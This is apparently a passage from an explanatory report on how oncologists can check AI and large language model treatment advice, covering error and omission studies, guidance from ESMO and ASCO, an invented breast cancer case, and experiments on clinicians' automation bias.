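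The cancer stage deserves particular attention. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scored 30 models on decisions from work-up to treatment and counted errors and omissions separately. Three of the models had error rates of 39%, 46% and 72% on staging decisions. Their error rates on treatment decisions were only 2% to 4%, but they left out 26% to 30% of what the scoring sheet required. These results are a reason to check the stage for errors and the treatment plan mainly for omissions.

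Dates also need checking, because a real biomarker result can mislead if a later test has replaced it. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most errors were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences. One of the main types was a wrong date or order of events in a largely accurate summary.

This comparison doesn't catch bad reasoning from correct facts. In a lymphoma case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly read that the patient took co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which doctors give to prevent infections in people with weakened immunity. It assumed that HIV had weakened the patient's immunity and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The evaluator thought that the medicines more likely followed chemotherapy or a transplant, and that the lymphoma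 had returned. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, a Mayo Clinic team found reasoning errors in 23% of GPT-4's interpretations of oncology notes, most of them of this kind. The oncologist should therefore check which entry in the record supports each conclusion, as well as whether each fact is correct.

The clinician can also overlook a wrong fact. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports that oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors researchers had inserted into complex simulated discharge summaries.

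### Listing what is missing

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The breast surgery team gave 84% of its AI summaries a high score for accuracy but rated 45% negatively for leaving out relevant information. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found the same pattern in hospital summaries outside oncology, where AI systems contradicted the record at rates of 10% to 25% and omissions were consistently more common.

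Some omissions result from when an AI summary is drafted or where the hospital stores its data. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on a ten-week hospital pilot in which an AI tool drafted summaries overnight. Many of the items missing from the summaries were events that happened after drafting, or laboratory and pathology results that the hospital kept outside the clinical notes. Cancer clinicians face the same risk because a biomarker result often arrives as a separate document from an outside laboratory.

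The practical remedy is a fixed list, written without the AI, on which the oncologist marks each item as present, pending, not done or not found. The last three look identical in a summary that omits the test, but only "not done" is a reason to order it. Gaps in a record can also lead an AI to invent clinical details, as Miriam Koopman, a co-author of European guidance on LLMs, warned in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*.

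### Comparing the advice with current medicine

A recommendation that fits the patient can still be out of date or contradict the guideline. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two LLMs that a hospital ran on its own computers, and sorted the tumor board's comments about possible hazards:

| Type of error | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 patients | 4 patients |
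| Misinterpretation of the case | 3 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Semantic (wording) | 0 | 1 |

The factual errors often concerned further treatment after surgery. In some cases, the models advised no further treatment for patients who had risk factors, and in others they advised it for patients who had none. A guideline check can catch these errors because guidelines specify which risk factors call for more treatment. It wouldn't catch a case in which a model mistook a tissue sample for an operation that had left cancer behind. The guideline calls for more treatment after such an operation, so the advice would have looked correct.

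The oncologist should look up the guideline's edition date and the drug's current approval herself, even if the tool searches outside sources. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, notes that tools that do this can retrieve incomplete, outdated or irrelevant material. The newest treatments are the most likely to be missing. In OncLive's *Emphasizing the Importance of Vigilance When Using AI in Oncology* (2026), the oncologist Matthew Kurian urges clinicians to check AI output, especially when new data may not be published yet.

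The clinician can open a cited paper to check not only that it exists, but also that it covers patients like this one and supports the specific sentence that cites it. Some of GPT-4o's references in the Oncotype DX study failed this test. Checking sources won't reveal a better trial that the AI didn't cite, so it doesn't replace consulting the guideline.

Dose, interactions and the order of treatments need a separate check because a guideline may name the right drug without mentioning the patient's other medicines. One summary in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* described a switch from the blood thinner fondaparinux to apixaban as if the patient were just starting treatment. The drug name was right, but a reader wouldn't have known to ask why fondaparinux was stopped. A pharmacist can often do this check better than the oncologist.

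### Classifying the disagreement

If the AI's advice still differs from the provisional plan, the reason for the difference determines what to do:

- **A wrong fact:** discard the advice. If the oncologist corrects the fact and runs the tool again, she has to check the new answer too.
- **A missing fact:** get the result, if the treatment can wait.
- **An outdated or unsupported claim:** follow the current evidence.
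- **A flaw in the oncologist's own plan:** change the plan. Without this category, the check would only ever find fault with the AI.
- **A defensible alternative:** discuss it with colleagues or the patient.

The note in the record can be two sentences long, but it should include what the AI advised, what the clinician did and why. If the note is only "AI reviewed", no one can find out later whether an override was right.

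| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional plan | Plausible advice that differs from sound practice | Mistakes the clinician shares with the AI |
| Facts against the record | Wrong stage, biomarker, date or earlier treatment | Errors in the record itself; faulty inferences |
| Missing items | Pending tests, unmentioned illnesses | Anything not on the list |
| Guideline and approval | Outdated drugs, over- and undertreatment | Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient |
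| Cited sources | Invented or irrelevant references | Better evidence that the AI didn't cite |
| Dose, interactions, order | Harmful details of a suitable treatment | Medicines the patient hasn't mentioned |

The last two steps of the procedure stop the clinician from treating a factual mistake in the advice as a second opinion, and they leave evidence for later review. They don't find new errors.

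### Summaries and the Mayo Clinic evaluation

Tumor boards often rely on a summary rather than the full record, so errors in the summary are especially important. Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator is software that writes such summaries. Blondeel, Codella and Preston (2025) presented it in *Demo* for use in molecular tumor boards. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic then tested it on past patients in a controlled setting and described the results in a preprint, *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*.

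The software summarized up to 1,000 of each patient's most recent notes for breast, liver and biliary, and brain tumor boards. Five physicians submitted 57 survey responses, scoring qualities such as factuality, completeness and safety from 0 to 4. Average scores were above 2.8 for every quality, and most medians were 3. The reviewers could ask the software about missing details before scoring, so the scores may overstate how good the initial summary was.

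An automated measure called TBFact compared the summaries with reference summaries. Recall was higher than precision, meaning the software captured much of the expected content but also added a good deal that wasn't in the references. This extra material could be true and useful, true and irrelevant, or false, so low precision doesn't show how many facts were wrong. The preprint's abstract gives no count of wrong or missing facts, and a service can't use it to estimate how many errors a clinician would have to find in each summary.

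The reviewers liked having links to sources, which are the main aid to checking, but some links didn't work or didn't lead to the original document. If a summary says "EGFR negative" and links to a later clinic note that repeats the phrase, the reader may confirm only that someone else wrote it, without seeing the laboratory report.

The evaluation concludes that its findings do not establish clinical safety or readiness for routine use. Even so, LLM summaries are probably stronger than LLM recommendations. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, which used data from at least four institutions, clinicians gave summaries average scores of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, and recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6. However, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) observed in *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* that oncologists can become overconfident in good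 summaries.

### An illustrative case

The following patient and AI output are invented, and the case is not treatment advice. In October 2026, a 64-year-old woman sees her oncologist about breast cancer that has spread to her liver and bones. The cancer is ER-positive, meaning its cells carry the estrogen receptor, and HER2-negative. It grew while she was taking letrozole, which lowers estrogen, and palbociclib, which slows cell division.

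| | AI output | Patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment | Letrozole with palbociclib | Same |
| ESR1 gene | No mutation | No mutation in a biopsy three years ago; mutation in a blood test two weeks ago |
| Other medicines | Not mentioned | List last updated a year ago |
| Recommendation | Fulvestrant alone. An ESR1 mutation would not change this, because regulators have approved no treatment specifically for it. | |

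The ESR1 gene carries the instructions for the estrogen receptor. Mutations in it often appear during treatment with drugs like letrozole and help the cancer resist those drugs. Before reading the AI's advice, the oncologist reads the blood test and writes, "ESR1 mutated. Change hormone treatment, look up current options."

She compares the AI's facts with the record and finds the error: the tool had used a genuine but old result. Her list of missing items shows that nobody has updated the patient's medicines. The patient says another doctor has just prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic.

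She then looks up current approvals. According to OncLive, the US Food and Drug Administration approved imlunestrant plus abemaciclib on September 18, 2026, for ER-positive, HER2-negative advanced breast cancer that has an ESR1 mutation and has progressed on hormone treatment. The patient meets each of these conditions, so the AI's claim that no such treatment exists is out of date. Its advice to use fulvestrant alone is based on that claim. The paper it cites shows that fulvestrant can work in ER-positive cancer, but it doesn't support ignoring the mutation.

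Approval makes a treatment available but doesn't prove it is the best choice for this woman. The oncologist still needs the current guideline to see how the combination ranks against other options, especially after palbociclib, which belongs to the same class of drugs as abemaciclib. Suppose the guideline lists the combination as suitable. The oncologist then checks the dose with a pharmacist, who points out that clarithromycin raises the level of abemaciclib in the blood.

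The AI used the wrong ESR1 result and outdated information about approvals, so the oncologist discards its recommendation. The remaining options are imlunestrant plus abemaciclib or a single hormone-blocking drug, which would probably cause less diarrhea. She explains both to the patient, who chooses the combination, and they agree to start once the antibiotic has cleared. She records: "AI advised fulvestrant, using old ESR1 result and unaware of September approval. Imlunestrant plus abemaciclib chosen; start after clarithromycin."

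The oncologist could have missed either error by checking only for the other. If she had corrected only the ESR1 result, the AI's advice would have stayed the same, because the AI had also said that the mutation didn't matter. If she had looked up only the new approval, she would have concluded that it didn't apply, because she would still have believed that the patient didn't have the mutation.

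### What clinicians do when the AI disagrees

Few clinicians work through advice this methodically. The most detailed observation comes from intensive care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. All four had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the clinicians decided whether to change their intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They worked without AI for one patient and with it for three.

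The researchers grouped the clinicians by how they used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The AI never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed the AI completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

In 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI, the researchers found no sign that the AI's advice had influenced the clinician's choice. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its recommendation. Adding a chart of the patient features behind the advice led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful, but didn't noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

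These percentages don't measure whether the clinicians were right, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. The researchers had also deliberately chosen cases in which the AI departed from common practice, so ignoring it may have been sensible. But some clinicians who ignored the advice fixed on their own first assessment and then looked for faults in the AI's assessment. Clinicians who begin with a provisional plan risk doing the same.

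A clinician who negotiates with an AI recommendation, accepting part of it and changing the rest, may end up with a plan that neither the tool nor the guideline has evaluated. One clinician accepted the AI's advice to start a vasopressor, then looked at the record again and added fluids. An oncologist might similarly accept a drug combination but reduce one dose. The result may suit the patient better than either original plan, but the clinician should check its doses, interactions and order, even if she has already checked the AI's version.

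Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or the effect of raising the patient's legs. One said they would use such tests to settle a disagreement with the AI. Oncologists can do the same by repeating a biopsy or examining the patient, although the result may take weeks instead of minutes.

The evidence for oncology covers what oncologists say they would do. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a survey of 204 US oncologists, conducted between November 2022 and July 2023. If an AI selected a different regimen from their own, 36.8% said they would present both options and let the patient decide, which was the most common answer. The survey also found that 84.8% thought oncologists needed to be able to explain AI decision models, and 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions.

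Presenting both options respects the patient's choice when both are defensible, but it is a poor response to a factual error. In the illustrative case, offering the woman fulvestrant as "the AI's option" would have meant asking her to choose between a treatment based on her real test result and one based on an outdated result. The survey question didn't specify why the AI disagreed, and the survey began before most oncologists had used an LLM, so practice may have changed.

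### What ESMO and ASCO advise

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) convened 20 experts to write *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025). The guidance distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for clinicians and hospital background systems. For clinicians' tools, it calls for systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring, and warns against unsupervised use. Researchers from the cancer center NCT Dresden contributed to the guidance, and the center's *Safe use of large language models in oncology* adds that clinicians' tools require "explicit human accountability".

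The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published six principles for AI in oncology in May 2024 and updated them a year later. The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology* lists them as transparency, informed stakeholders, fairness, accountability, oversight and privacy, and human-centered application. Under these principles, patients should know when AI contributes to a decision, but they include no method for an oncologist to check whether a recommendation is right.

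ASCO's more practical advice is about its own Guidelines Assistant, which answers questions only from ASCO guidelines and cites them. Clifford Hudis, ASCO's chief executive, described it as a way to reach the relevant passage, after which "you then read the original source material" and consider whether it applies. He also said it was not a clinical decision support tool. Reading the cited source is a useful way to check a recommendation against the guideline, but it doesn't check the facts about the patient.

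### The time a full check takes

Fully checking an AI recommendation can take as long as deciding without AI. The CancerGUIDE doctors took about 46 minutes to choose a treatment from a full record, while the oncologist in Almeida and colleagues' study took about 95 minutes to verify one AI answer. The tasks were different, so these times don't show that checking takes twice as long, but they give little reason to expect it to be quick.

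Reported time savings depend on how much the clinician checks. In the Mayo evaluation, oncology fellows spent an average of 13.57 minutes less per patient reviewing an AI summary than writing one themselves, possibly because they already knew some of the cases. If a summary contains 30 facts that matter and confirming each takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 15 minutes, which is more than the time saved. In the overnight summary pilot that epocrates describes, median documentation time fell by up to 2.9 minutes for five of seven physicians, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Two-thirds of the physicians felt the tool saved them time.

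A busy oncologist will have to shorten the procedure. She should always check the facts that would change the choice of drug, the missing items and the drug's approval, because an error in any of them can make the whole recommendation wrong. She can save a full reading of the sources for advice that is unfamiliar or differs from her own plan. This shortcut means she will look least closely when she and the AI agree, including when both are wrong.

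## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Reviewing a recommendation protects the patient only if the clinician notices when it is wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers give clinicians wrong advice and record their decisions. Published results range from 7% of decisions to a fall in accuracy of almost 60 percentage points. Much of this variation arises because researchers designed their tests differently and counted different things.

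### Building a test

Researchers can plant errors in AI output, for example by changing "EGFR result pending" to "EGFR negative" in the summary of a lung cancer patient's record. Every clinician then faces the same mistake, and the researchers decide how serious and how obvious it is. But planted errors may not resemble the ones the tool really makes. Researchers can instead run a real tool on real cases and use the errors it makes, but then they can't choose the errors and need a reliable reference standard to find them.

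The test also needs a comparison with what clinicians would have decided without the wrong advice. Researchers can ask each clinician for a judgment before and after she sees the advice. But if she has just committed to an answer, she may resist the advice more than she would in a clinic where she reads the AI output first. Researchers can instead wait some weeks before showing her the advice, so that she forgets the case. Clinicians also change their minds without AI, and a second unaided judgment, from the same clinicians or another group, would show how often.

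Another option is to assign clinicians at random to groups that receive different advice. What the result means then depends on which groups the researchers compare:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No advice and wrong advice | Harm from wrong advice |
| No advice and correct advice | Benefit from correct advice |
| Correct advice and wrong advice | Harm from wrong advice plus the lost benefit of correct advice |

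A realistic error rate is the hardest thing to reproduce in these tests. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a clinician has to review 500 cases to see ten errors on average, so researchers usually make errors far more common. Clinicians who see frequent errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in practice, where months of correct advice give them little reason to check. Researchers can keep errors rare by recruiting more people. If 100 clinicians each review 25 cases, one of which contains wrong advice, each sees a 4% error rate, but researchers still collect 100 responses to wrong advice.

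Clinicians will probably also find more mistakes if the instructions tell them to look for mistakes. A test with such instructions measures whether they can recognize an error, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have looked for one unprompted.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the clinician still decides correctly. To be useful, it needs to be compared with accuracy on the same cases without advice. If oncologists choose the right treatment in 80% of cases without advice and in 50% of the same cases with wrong advice, the wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points.

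A stricter measure counts only cases in which a clinician first answers correctly, then sees wrong AI advice and changes to a wrong answer. Researchers call this a negative consultation. The measure excludes clinicians who were wrong from the start, because the AI did not cause their mistakes. The rate depends heavily on whether researchers divide the count by all decisions, only those with wrong advice, or only those with wrong advice and a correct first answer.

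If the judgment is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells. The AI's estimate is 70%, and the pathologist revises her estimate to 55%. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's 70%.

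The weight doesn't measure whether the change made the pathologist's estimate more accurate. If the true share is 65%, her error fell from 25 points to 10, but if it is 30%, her error rose from 10 points to 25. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so researchers have to report it alongside a measure of accuracy.

The formula also breaks down when the AI's estimate equals the first one, because the divisor is then zero. And it can give values outside the range from 0 to 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, partly avoided these problems with a variant that uses distances:

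reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

In the example above, this also gives 0.5. But suppose the pathologist distrusts the AI so much that she lowers her estimate from 40% to 25%. The original formula gives −0.5, which correctly shows a move away from the advice. The variant gives 15 ÷ (45 + 15), or 0.25, which looks like mild reliance on the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway from one's own estimate toward advice (a weight of about 0.5) if the advice is well intentioned and independent of that estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way. In a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI tool, the average weight was 0.54.

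### Right answers overturned by a real AI model

Rosbach and colleagues asked 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of breast and colorectal cancer tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a molecular test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor DNA. A pathologist who overestimates the percentage may therefore send an inadequate sample for testing and get a false negative result. In the lung cancer example, a patient with an EGFR mutation could also be reported as "EGFR negative" for this reason.

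The participants first judged the images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model's mistakes were realistic because the researchers planted no errors and took most of the test images from different collections than the one they had used to train it on breast cancer images. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

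The AI helped on average. When the participants had no time limit, their estimates were 13.6 percentage points from the true value without the AI and 11.7 points with it.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a cutoff as the true value. The cutoff was 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. The participants made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of them (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side of the cutoff after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong moved to the correct side after seeing a correct AI estimate.

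By this measure, the AI's advice turned right answers wrong slightly more often than it turned wrong answers right, even though it improved participants' average accuracy. This can happen because any move toward the true value improves the average, but an answer only changes between right and wrong if it crosses 25%. A service that looked only at average error would have missed how often the advice made right answers wrong.

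The 7% understates how often wrong estimates led participants to abandon right answers, because the researchers divided the 38 cases by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for a quarter of the images, participants could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one at most 140 times, and they did so at least 27% of the time.

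But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Estimates of tumor cells vary a good deal, and a pathologist who says 24% one week could say 26% two weeks later without the AI. The experiment had no second round without the AI, so it can't show how many answers would have crossed the cutoff anyway. Small variations probably don't explain most of the cases, because the final estimates in these 38 were an average of 23.6 points from the true value.

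The participants were partly able to tell good advice from bad. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference could arise even if participants did not judge the AI's advice. If a pathologist's first estimate was poor, a second look would tend to bring her closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI estimate.

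In an earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded that the pathologists were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgment. They based this on how often the pathologists switched, which was in 67 of 560 estimates (12%). The share of disagreements that ended in a switch would be a better test, and it must be higher than 12% because the AI and the pathologist often agreed.

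### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, produced much larger numbers. Sánchez's review describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

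| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These falls are measured from accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, especially the inexperienced ones, so part of the fall comes from losing that help. Still, 19.8% accuracy is low, and radiologists working alone would be very unlikely to do so badly. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighboring categories can differ only in degree of suspicion.

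Three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. A lower error rate would reduce the total damage. With wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy works out at about 62%. If 3% were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, it would be about 78%. But they might respond differently, because people trust a tool more when it is nearly always right.

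The study of ten British breast-screening readers, which tracked their eye movements as they examined 60 sets of mammograms, did include readings without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Comparing readings with and without AI gives a better estimate of harm than comparing wrong advice with correct advice, but this study had very few readers, and the researchers had selected images to include more AI errors than usual. The readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's marks were wrong.

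### Physicians trained to use a language model

Radiologists can check an AI's reading by looking at the image again. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, ran a trial to test whether physicians notice errors in an LLM's written advice. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

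The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the investigators meant these errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors.

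The physicians could ignore the recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
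|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one average minus the other, and the adjusted difference comes from a statistical model. A claim that wrong advice lowered performance by 14 points may therefore refer to either the adjusted difference in reasoning scores or the raw difference in first-choice diagnoses.

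Neither version measures harm relative to working without AI, because the trial had no group without it. If physicians would have scored 80% on these cases unaided, the flawed advice lowered scores by 6.7 points, and correct advice raised the other group's scores by the remaining 4.9 points of the raw gap. If they would have scored 84.9% unaided, the whole gap is harm. The earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores, gives some support to the idea that most of the gap is harm, but it used different cases and doctors.

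All the physicians in the trial had received the training, and untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless. It does show that physicians were still susceptible to errors the investigators thought they should catch, even after 20 hours of instruction that included practice in evaluating AI answers critically. In a later trial with 72 trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warnings about doubtful answers raised scores by 7.6 points.

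### Experience and time pressure

In the mammography experiment, accuracy fell by 23 points less among very experienced radiologists than among inexperienced ones. But the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating in more than half the cases with a wrong suggestion. A cancer service would therefore be unwise to treat a senior doctor's signature as proof that the AI's advice was checked.

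The pathology experiment also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15. Reliance fell by about 0.06 per band on their scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. Most participants had more than 15 years of experience and only two had less than five, so the estimate for beginners is uncertain.

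Rosbach and colleagues point out that relying less on AI can also mean rejecting correct advice. In the mammography experiment, experienced readers relied less on the AI, yet they were slightly more accurate than the other readers when its suggestion was correct. Their greater skill may have made up for any correct suggestions they rejected.

Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. But seeing the AI's estimate raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5, and pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A clinician's confidence after reading the AI's advice is therefore harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the advice itself.

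Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving participants ten seconds for half the images. They expected the time limit to increase the number of overturned answers, but the count was 19 out of 280 both with and without it. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The time limit did increase average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The overturned answers were also further from the truth with the limit, off by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers interpret this as more severe automation bias, which is possible, but they didn't test the difference statistically. The errors varied so widely that a gap of this size between two sets of 19 answers could well be due to chance.

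Some earlier experiments outside medicine found that people depend more on automation when they are short of time, and others found that they depend on it less. A countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure in a clinic. Pathologists are usually short of time because they have many samples to get through, and they can spend longer on a difficult one by hurrying the next, which a countdown prevents. So the pathology experiment gives reasonable evidence that hurried clinicians rely more on AI, but it doesn't establish whether they make more wrong decisions as a result.

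### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians who accept wrong advice at first might still discover the tool's faults by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who identified themselves as physicians on an online research platform.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an experimental drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, half of whom an AI had labeled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

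In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 (70 minus 20) in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
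|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug** | | | |
| Labeled highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Labeled low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug** | | | |
| Labeled highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Labeled low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected which patients the physicians treated and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labelled low-sensitivity. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients with the other label.

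Only part of the error in the second experiment came from the AI. The physicians rated the useless drug as moderately effective even for patients the AI had labeled as having low sensitivity. People often make this mistake when most patients recover anyway, because they see many recoveries after treatment and credit the treatment. The AI's labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

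The physicians' own choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, and so saw the outcome without the drug in only about three. A clinician who nearly always follows a tool's advice has the same problem, because she rarely sees what happens when she doesn't follow it.

Even a careful physician could not have been certain that the labels were wrong, because recovery rates among about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other can easily differ by 15 points by chance. But chance differences would have favored each group about equally often, so if the physicians had relied only on what they saw, their average ratings for the two groups should have been close to equal, but they differed by 18.5 points.

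It is less clear whether this was a failure of judgment. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow tested protocols over impressions from a few dozen patients, which usually serves patients well. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference, but they argue, rightly, that the recovery rates should at least have brought the effectiveness ratings closer together.

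The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a source other than AI. Members of the public made the same errors in an earlier version that didn't mention AI, so the physicians may have been responding to an official-looking label rather than to AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not predict how strongly they followed the labels, so a service can't assume that clinicians who are skeptical of AI will resist wrong labels.

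The invented disease came with almost none of the information a doctor would normally use to question a label, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. But the feedback was much better than any oncologist gets, because it was immediate, covered every patient, and gave a clear yes or no. Even when an oncologist finally learns how a patient has done, she can't tell whether another treatment would have worked better.

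### Why the results range from 7% to almost 60 points

The same behavior can produce very different percentages. In an invented example, the AI gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 decisions. Clinicians working alone would have been right in 80 of those 100 cases. The wrong advice overturns 40 of those 80 right answers and changes nothing else. The last column assumes the AI is wrong in 300 cases and clinicians respond in the same way.

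| Measure | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overturned, as a share of all decisions | 4% | 12% |
| Fall in accuracy when the advice is wrong | 40 points (80% to 40%) | 40 points |
| Right answers overturned, as a share of right first answers when the advice is wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Relative increase in wrong decisions when the advice is wrong | 200% (20% to 60%) | 200% |

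The 7% from the pathology experiment belongs in the top row, where the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. The falls of 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment belong in the second row. However, they are measured against correct advice, so they are probably larger than they would be if measured against no advice.

The 11.6-point gap in the Lahore trial is an average over all six cases, and in three of those both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. If ChatGPT also affected only the 70% of physicians who consulted it, the gap among them was about 33 points. Under these assumptions, the Lahore result is closer to the mammography result than it looks.

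Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a 26% higher risk of a wrong clinical decision when decision support gave wrong advice. They credit it to David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017). It combined studies of tasks such as reading heart tracings and giving medicines. The 26% is a relative increase, so if clinicians would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, the bad advice would raise that to about 25%. The estimate predates LLMs, and tools that write fluent explanations may have a different effect.

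Rosbach and colleagues also note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range in a 2012 review of overturned answers in other specialties. They take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across clinical settings. The match is weak evidence for that, because a rate calculated over all decisions rises with the AI's error rate. Two studies can both report 7% even if clinicians followed nearly every AI error in one and few in the other.

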